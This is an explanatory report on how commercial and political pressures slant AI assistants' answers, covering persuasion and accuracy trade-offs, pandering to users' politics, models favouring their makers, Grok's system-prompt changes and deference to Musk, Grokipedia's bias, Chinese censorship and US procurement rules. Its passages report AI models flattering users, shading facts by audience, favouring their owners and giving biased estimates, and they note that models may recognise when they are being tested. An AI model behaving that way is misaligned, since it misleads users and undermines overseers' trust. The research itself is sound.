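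Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for a particular position. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot could then draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to change the participant's mind the most.

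For Llama models, this made the conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. An AI fact-checker scored each claim out of 100, and claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Its scores matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly well. The loss of accuracy is small, but it came from a reward that contained nothing about lying.

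Other comparisons showed larger losses of accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. The two versions were probably about the same size, so the difference presumably comes from how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company was aiming at persuasion, approval or something else. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training that the researchers could identify made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

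Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made models more persuasive once they allowed for the total number of claims. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, by about 0.30 points for each additional one, and those that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

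That seems to conflict with the Old Bailey experiment, where invented evidence tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief. The experiment's rules may explain the difference, because a prosecutor with a short, fixed list of evidence can add material only by making it up, while a chatbot discussing immigration can draw on many true facts. The juror was also another language model, which may have been easier to persuade than a person.

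A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained. But the participants were paid, and few people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about transport policy. Hackenburg and colleagues think this reluctance may be the main limit on such persuasion in practice.

### Different answers for different users

If training has taught commercial assistants to please, their answers should vary with the user's politics. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and Grok in *AI Pandering*, in January and February 2026. They used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to play five kinds of American, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in three tones. These simulated users argued with the assistants about immigration, election security and vaccine safety. They never stated their ideology, so the assistants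 had to infer it.

The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

The problem may be less serious than the range of 60% to 90% suggests. The researchers measured agreement partly by the artificial user's own verdict, a code word it used to end the conversation once it judged that it had won. An assistant could also easily accept many of the views without saying anything false. The right-wing populist held that people have a right to question official medical claims and that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act. The mainstream liberal held that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, which an accurate assistant should endorse anyway.

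The direct questions at the end of each conversation are better evidence of distortion. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied it in over 85% of its answers to centrist and liberal users, but in only about 60% to 70% of its answers to the most conservative users. The remaining answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Conservative users still received the correct information, but more often in a form that made the question sound more open than it was.

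The assistants' answers changed little or not at all on questions that left less room for hedging. In practically every conversation, ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming did not depend on the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the assistants adapt their answers where they can do so without obvious misinformation. Many questions about politics and history leave room for this.

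Artificial users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit. They also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). For each point higher the user scored, ChatGPT scored 0.32 points higher. However, repeating the other person's words is normal in conversation and can make an answer easier to follow without changing its substance.

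### An earlier test with quieter results

A smaller study from the year before, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025), found less adaptation in some of the same areas. It tested GPT-4o with a Republican, a Democratic or a blank user profile. The researchers conveyed each user's politics by storing four views, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

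ChatGPT's political priorities varied with the user's politics. When researchers asked it for three ways to improve America, it suggested finishing physical barriers on the border if the custom instructions contained a Republican's views, and automatic voter registration if they contained an equivalent Democrat's. But when they asked for three news stories, its choice was unrelated to the user's politics, and its answers about scientific news and the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

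Both studies found that answers change little on settled facts and a good deal on matters of opinion. Their results differ on news, probably in large part because they asked different questions. Bisbee and colleagues asked which sources to follow, which a model can answer by guessing the user's taste, while Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked what had happened in March 2025. Their users also gave a much weaker signal, a few stored sentences rather than a long argument in the same conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once per user, and the news stories varied greatly from day to day, so they could easily have missed a moderate political pattern.

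The researchers also found that ChatGPT did not always give in to the user. They first tried to get the Republican's views into its memory by arguing for them, but it kept producing counter-arguments through 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 expressing worry about vaccines. They then ordered it to remember the opinions instead.

Neither study shows that money caused the adaptation. The abstract of *AI Pandering* calls chatbots "engagement-optimized", but the researchers did not vary the models' training. One of their side experiments suggests another cause. When they asked for restaurant recommendations, ChatGPT suggested health food to the most left-wing user about three times as often as to any other. No one gains much from that, and stereotypes in the training text would be enough to explain it. The same stereotypes could influence what an assistant tells a conservative about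 elections.

The artificial users' wishes and expectations also did not vary separately, as a test based on Egorov and Sonin's model would require. The right-wing populist both distrusted elections and wanted others to distrust them, so we can't tell from the study whether an assistant was protecting the user's feelings or deferring to the user's supposed knowledge.

### Does flattery drive customers away?

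The main reason to doubt that flattery is profitable is that customers may come to recognize it as insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic assistant less useful, and people in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey rated neutral answers higher. OpenAI's quick reversal of a sycophantic update in April 2025 also suggests that blatant flattery has a commercial cost.

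Perceived political bias can also reduce an assistant's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less successful at correcting them if they had first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side. This only partly supports the objection, because a flattering assistant is biased in the user's favour, which gives the user little reason to complain. An assistant that corrects people is more likely to look hostile, so fear of losing their trust could lead a company to soften its corrections.

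A more direct test found that misleading people can increase their trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) allowed language models to lie while arguing for or against conspiracy theories. Compared with people who heard the case against a conspiracy, those who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative and collaborative and reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, but in ordinary use nobody arranges a correction, and satisfied users have no particular reason to look for one.

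Trust therefore protects users mainly when they can tell that something is wrong. Users objected to the GPT-4o update within a weekend because the flattery was obvious and millions of people saw it at once. A slightly softer answer about voter fraud would probably not provoke the same reaction.

Commercial pressure on OpenAI continued after the rollback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. The newer GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A friendlier assistant is not necessarily less accurate, but a company that measures success by daily users has to check accuracy separately, because people can enjoy a wrong answer and come back the next day.

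## Do AI systems favour their owners?

Some AI models go easier on their own maker's scandals than on those of other companies. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) compared 21 models from seven companies and found this favouritism at four: xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. It was strongest at xAI. The company's owner, Elon Musk, has also publicly complained about the political answers of its assistant, Grok, and promised to change them.

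### How models discuss their makers' scandals

Finke and Casper collected 206 damaging news stories about the seven companies, mainly from the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. They gave the models these stories with 25 different questions. One asked for a summary, and others asked whether the story was accurate, how it reflected on the chief executive, or whether the user should boycott the company. Judge models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and completeness, with higher scores for answers kinder to the company. The researchers did not tell the judges which model had written an answer.

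One story described Grok looking up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When the user asked how to treat xAI in light of this, Grok 4.3 advised "No changes needed" and attributed the episode to a "transient reasoning quirk".

That may even be sound advice. One kind answer proves little, because some stories are less serious than others and some models are kind to every company. Finke and Casper therefore modelled the score of an answer as

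$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

where μ is the overall average, α is the general kindness of model *i*, and β reflects how mild story *j* is. The terms γ and ν adjust for the judge and the question, and ε is whatever remains. χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own company and −½ when it is not. That makes θ, the partiality score, the extra kindness that a company's models show towards it.

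Suppose Grok's answers average 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 for stories about xAI and 0.50 for the rest. If other companies' models also score 0.10 higher on the xAI stories, those stories are probably milder, and Grok's partiality is zero. If the other models score 0.05 lower on the xAI stories, Grok's partiality is roughly 0.15.

| Company | Partiality score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
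| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A score of 1 would mean that a model always answered as favourably as possible about its own company and as harshly as possible about every other. No usable model could come close to that, so xAI's 0.15 is larger than it looks. It equals about 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale. OpenAI's score equals about 0.14 of a point, too little to notice in a single conversation.

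For each of the top four companies, chance would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tries. The intervals for Alibaba, Meta and Google are narrow and include zero, so any favouritism there is probably smaller than OpenAI's. But the results for the two Chinese companies are based on few stories. The automatic search found ten about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, and the researchers added 15 more by hand.

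At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. This may not mean much, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.032, which is practically the same. Finke and Casper also point out that newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Could training data or caution explain it?

A model might treat a story differently if the events happened after its training data ended. Finke and Casper repeated the analysis, adjusting for this, and the scores hardly changed. xAI's stayed at 0.148 and Anthropic's fell from 0.047 to 0.045. They also found no sign that judge models favoured their own makers.

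The adjustment does not rule out other effects of training data. Favourable coverage on the open web should influence every company's models, so it would mostly cancel out. But a company may also train its models on text that its rivals do not have, such as its employees' writing, which probably describes the company more favourably. Finke and Casper mention this as one way a company could unintentionally make a model loyal.

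A model that doubts every accusation helps all companies equally, so general caution cancels out too. But Anthropic's models showed some selective caution, which does not cancel out. A keyword search flagged doubts about whether the story was real in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes suggested that the user might be testing whether it would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic.

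Anthropic's published principles for Claude could encourage it to favour the company. In them, Anthropic tells the model not to privilege the company's interests, but also to be careful about causing the company reputational or legal harm. However, Claude was the only assistant in the study that sometimes told the user who had made it and advised scepticism for that reason.

A model may also favour its maker simply because its prompt identifies who its maker is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match company names with pleasant and unpleasant words. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of the matches. When the prompt identified it as Google's model, the figure fell to 10%. Models even favoured "Ramp AI", a company the researchers had invented, when the prompt described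 them as its product.

Nobody had trained those models to be loyal to Ramp AI, so a model can come to favour its maker without anyone at the company wanting it to. But this unintended preference cannot explain the whole pattern in the news stories. Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, yet those companies' models showed no detectable partiality about scandals. The models Lehr and colleagues tested were also older.

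A different kind of test supports the result for Anthropic. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, changing only the company in which the user was thinking of investing. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased *against* Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison.

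Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning about the bubble but rarely acknowledged that its estimate was biased. A user who saw the warning might reasonably conclude the model had already corrected for the bias.

Betley and colleagues come closer to a counterfactual audit than Finke and Casper do, because they could change one name in a question and keep the rest the same. Neither study varied how much a company stood to earn, so they can show that a model favours its maker but not that the maker's income is the reason.

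### Grok's changing instructions

Outsiders know more about the causes of slant at xAI because the company has published many of Grok's system prompts. In 2025 the *New York Times* used these prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The reporters asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

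By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Those counts are weaker evidence than they seem. More than half of 41 could be as few as 21, and a third is about 14. If each answer that moved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten. Stronger evidence is that particular answers changed soon after Musk objected to them.

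In June 2025 Grok told a user on X, Musk's social network, that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. After another user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July Grok's system prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. When the *Times* then asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The two answers could both be true, since the first concerns deaths and the second incidents, but the second left out the better-supported finding that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier.

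Another change to Grok matched one of Musk's favourite causes. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and its answer changed to low fertility rates, according to WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida.

xAI also told Grok which sources to doubt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. An instruction like this can affect answers on any subject in the news, including many that its author never considered.

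The *Times* analysis compared the public version of Grok with a business version that runs without these instructions. The business version gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that much of the public version's slant came from the system prompt, although The Decoder's summary doesn't give the size of the difference.

The instructions a company gives its AI system can be hard to control. In early July, after xAI had told it to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for about a week. In May, a single employee was able to add a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without colleagues' agreement, and Grok repeated it to the public until xAI removed it.

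### When Grok looked up Musk's opinions

Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's views without being told to. When a user asked about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". In its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence", according to the Ars Technica article *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

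The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in Grok's system prompt to consult Musk. According to Ars Technica, he thought the model had probably inferred that Musk's views were relevant because Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI had no opinions of its own, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. An earlier version of the prompt, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), already told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values".

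If xAI's explanation is right, the model deferred to its owner although nobody had asked it to. The behaviour was unusually easy to see because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training could give the same answer without searching.

### Grok since 2025

Later tests still find Grok to the right of its rivals, but they differ on how far. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that Grok was the only one of eight models to lean right, though the lean was not statistically significant. Forum AI's audit in May 2026 found a clearer lean.

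*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 proposals from the Swedish election campaign. Grok's positions were the least like the others'. It scored +1.55 on allowing the deportation of dual citizens, for example, while the other five averaged +0.68. On this and several other proposals about crime and immigration, all the models' scores were positive on average, and Grok differed mainly in the strength of its position. On creating a third legal gender, it took the opposite side, at −0.46 against their +0.83.

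*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers towards the views of both liberal and conservative users. Grok 4.3 did this only for conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Grok's average position hardly changed between versions, so an ordinary test of political lean would have found little difference.

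### An encyclopedia written by Grok

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would contain the whole truth.

Most Grokipedia articles were adapted from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly every article within three days of the launch and used software to compare their meaning with Wikipedia's. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. These were on average 90% similar to the originals, compared with 77% for the rest. Some articles without the notice also contained passages copied word for word, including typos.

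Grok concentrated its rewriting on biographies, politics, history and society, and left more of the articles on technology, sport and literature close to the originals. Articles on subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial were 73% similar to the originals on average, compared with 82% for other articles. For example, Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States opened with a history of partisan newspapers and the internet, while Grokipedia's defined the subject as the "left-liberal slant" of major news outlets.

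Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but its sources were less reliable on average. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. These were a tiny share of its citations, but Wikipedia cited neither site.

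Wikipedia predictably does better by its own editors' standards, but it also did better on a separate set of reliability ratings compiled from several expert sources. Websites with good scores made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, although he and Mantzarlis did the study independently.

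Grokipedia also cited about 1,050 public conversations between X users and Grok. Its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, took a sentence from a conversation in which a user began by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A user's hostile question can therefore shape an encyclopedia article for which Grok is both the source and the author.

### How Grokipedia describes politicians

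The largest international comparison, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), audited 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. It used four models to judge whether each article was biased for or against its subject. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. In both encyclopedias, most of the articles rated as biased were too favourable to their subjects.

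The judges scored articles from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On Grokipedia, the politician's economic views affected the score most. An increase of one standard deviation in the party's economic conservatism raised the score by 0.22, while an equal increase in its support for gay rights lowered the score by 0.10. On Wikipedia, the same increase in support for gay rights raised the score by 0.08, and economic views made no detectable difference. Politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's scores, compared with 6% in Wikipedia's.

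All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. Grok rated 66% of Grokipedia's articles as neutral, compared with 70% of Wikipedia's. Much of the overall gap comes from Claude, the strictest judge, which rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles and 35% of Wikipedia's as neutral. The researchers took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's rules. When they removed this definition for a sample of 200 articles, about 94% of the ratings kept the same direction. They did not check the ratings against those of human readers.

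Koch and Posztos (2026) offer a different interpretation in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They compared the biographies of 1,614 Democrats and Republicans, and updated their data five days after the November 2026 midterm elections. A classifier estimated whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia says that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia begins the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author was conservative rose from almost zero to almost one.

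About nine in ten Republican biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. Voting records in Congress largely explained the difference. Let *x* be a politician's voting score, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The average shift to the right on Grokipedia is then

$$0.067 + 0.227x$$

Grokipedia shifts a Republican with a score of 0.5 to the right by 0.18, hardly moves a Democrat at −0.3, and shifts a very liberal Democrat at −0.6 to the left by 0.07. It therefore exaggerates the distance between the two ends of American politics and moves the range somewhat to the right overall.

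Koch and Posztos think Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would explain why articles about liberals have a liberal tone, which a simple preference for Republicans would not. But their classifier cannot distinguish describing a politician's positions from agreeing with them, and a longer article may describe more positions. They did find a similar pattern in the articles closest to Wikipedia's length.

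Both studies found that Grokipedia and Wikipedia treat conservatives differently, but they seem to disagree about liberals, perhaps partly because they measured different things. An article can describe a politician in liberal terms and still be critical, so Koch and Posztos's classifier could rate it as more liberal while Vlahos and colleagues' judges rate it as less favourable. Vlahos and colleagues also studied politicians from many countries and assigned each one their party's ideology.

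Grokipedia can influence people who never visit it. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote. Other companies' assistants can therefore repeat its slant when they search the web, even if those companies have no interest in Musk's politics.

### xAI's case

xAI says that it is correcting a bias that already exists. It promotes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral, and Musk argues that Wikipedia inherits a left-wing slant because it treats the established press as reliable. An AI trained on that material would presumably inherit the slant too.

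There is some evidence for the premise. Most other assistants lean left in tests. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Wikipedia's articles tend to associate right-of-centre public figures with mildly or moderately more negative sentiment. Other scholars attribute some of Wikipedia's bias to its editors, who are disproportionately young, white, Western and male. The audit itself found that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians.

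The evidence that xAI's remedy works is much weaker. A politician's ideology predicts an article's tone considerably better in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, and Grokipedia's sources are worse. Correcting Wikipedia's bias should have had the opposite effect on both. Koch and Posztos's results are less decisive here because they measure how far Grokipedia is from Wikipedia, not which of the two is closer to neutral.

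Grok can be compared with its business version, whose answers resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If those assistants are biased to the left, some movement to the right could be an improvement, depending on the particular answer. The change on political violence moved Grok away from the research, and a climate scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* thought the same of its answers about global warming.

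### Conviction, reputation or customers?

xAI could have three reasons to slant Grok's answers. Musk may want it to express his convictions, the company may want to protect its reputation, or it may want to attract customers who distrust other assistants. The distinction matters because a slant that Musk would pay for out of his own pocket is an owner's influence, but not commercial distortion.

A concern for xAI's reputation could explain Grok's favourable treatment of the company in the news stories. It would also fit an episode Finke and Casper describe from February 2025, when xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to the system prompt that blocked sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. But it does little to explain Grok's answers about fertility or the number of genders, which have no obvious bearing on the company's reputation.

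Musk's convictions explain those answers better, especially since some changes came so soon after his complaints. But this explanation has limits. Koch and Posztos found that 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money shifted right by 0.172 on Grokipedia, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that Grokipedia favours the candidates he backed.

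A wish to please customers is harder to separate from Musk's own convictions, because many of Grok's users on X share his politics. He complained about the answer on political violence after one of them had complained. The neutral version for businesses fits either motive, since xAI may have been giving each market what it wanted, or Musk may have cared only about the version the public sees.

Timoneda's experiment comes closest to distinguishing an owner's wish to spread his convictions from a wish to please customers. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives on abortion but gave liberals centrist answers. An owner who wanted to spread his convictions would presumably want liberals to hear them too, so this looks more like an effort to please one group of customers. It could also be a side effect of preference training, if conservative users supplied more of the ratings.

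A better test would use questions on which Musk and his audience disagree. In December 2024, for example, he defended visas for skilled foreign workers against many of his supporters. If a change to the system prompt moved Grok's answers about these visas towards Musk's view, that would suggest that the change reflected his convictions. A move towards his supporters' view would suggest a commercial motive.

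## Do companies change answers to keep markets and contracts?

An AI company could lose a market or a large contract if the government that controls it objects to the company's answers. For instance, a company could lose its permission to operate in China by giving an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The company might accept that loss, or it might change the answer, either for everyone or only for users in China.

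A company that cared only about profit would weigh four quantities. Let *V* be the profit at stake and *p* the amount by which changing the answer lowers the risk of losing it. Let *L* be the business the company would lose elsewhere if it changed the answer for everyone, and *k* the cost of running a separate version for one customer or country. The company changes the answer if

$$pV > \min(L, k)$$

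and runs a separate version if *k* is smaller than *L*. Suppose a contract is worth $200 million, and a certain answer adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing it. The company would then give up as much as $20 million to avoid that answer. If a separate version costs $8 million and changing the answer everywhere would drive away $30 million of other business, it builds the separate version. But if the question concerns an obscure event and hardly anyone would notice the change, *L* may be close to zero. The cheapest course is then to change the answer for the whole world.

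### What China requires

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of the existing censorship of websites and social media, most of which the government makes companies carry out. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, as well as content that harms "the nation's image".

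Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks services after launch. In 2025 it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive material.

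Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, and most of the models answered each question 100 times. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that the Chinese government had censored on social media.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also missed the key facts entirely more often, in about 8% to 22% (DeepSeek) of answers, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. The method for scoring accuracy agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so the smaller differences in error may not mean much.

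When the researchers asked about internet censorship, one model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", an answer that would suit a censor. Another wrong answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This error has no obvious benefit to a censor. The model probably fabricated the description because its training data contained too little about Liu, although censorship may be the reason so little was available.

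Missing text could also explain some of the refusals, since decades of censorship have removed many of these subjects from the Chinese web. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious about everything.

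The version of ChatGLM in the study, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and seven of the nine models date from that year, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models that Chinese companies sell today.

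### Where the law stops

In China, it is hard to distinguish slant required by law from commercial distortion. A company cannot know in advance which answers harm the nation's image, and officials are more likely to punish it for blocking too little than too much. The company therefore has a commercial reason to block more than officials have asked for.

There are some signs that companies change answers to keep markets and contracts. BaiChuan refused nearly twice as many questions as Ernie Bot, although the same rules applied to both. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. No law forbids such advice, and the refusal probably came from a crude filter. A company that lost money whenever it blocked a harmless question would presumably have built a better one.

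Restrictions on answers to users abroad look more like a business decision. If Chinese law covers only the service offered in China, a company could run a separate version for everyone else, but using one version everywhere is cheaper. Pan and Xu warn that firms outside China could unknowingly pass on the censorship in products they build on Chinese models.

### An American customer with conditions

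The American government has less power to forbid answers, but it is a very large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms, fails to fix the problem, and loses its contract as a result, it must pay for removing the system.

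The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

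Most of the argument since then has been over contract wording at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the agency's first two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported on the version that took effect on 19 October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

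| Version | What the contractor must do | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the AI follows the principles | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the example |
| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" that it follows them | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", whether through training data, system prompts or other means |
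| October 2026 clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective | No ban on partisan judgments, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

Companies mostly responded by objecting to the wording. Palantir, which supplies software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the June draft. It said holding a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does was irrational, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). A coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee that a model was neutral. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models give probabilistic answers and cannot be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to a Taiwanese report,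 SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The October clause gave companies much of what they wanted.

On 20 October the Pentagon issued its own contract templates and told its buyers that they must comply with the White House's directives but may adapt the contract language to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Removing bias or applying pressure?

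The government argues in the order that developers had already built social agendas into their models at the expense of accuracy, and that an agency should not spend public money on an inaccurate product. The order does not regulate the private market, and it lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. Most tests find that the leading assistants lean left, and these disclosures would help explain why.

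Critics object mainly to letting the government decide what counts as ideology. The order's definition of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which is clearly a distortion, but it also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model could hardly explain what historians have written about segregated housing without the concept of systemic racism, so a vendor might have to choose between the order's two principles.

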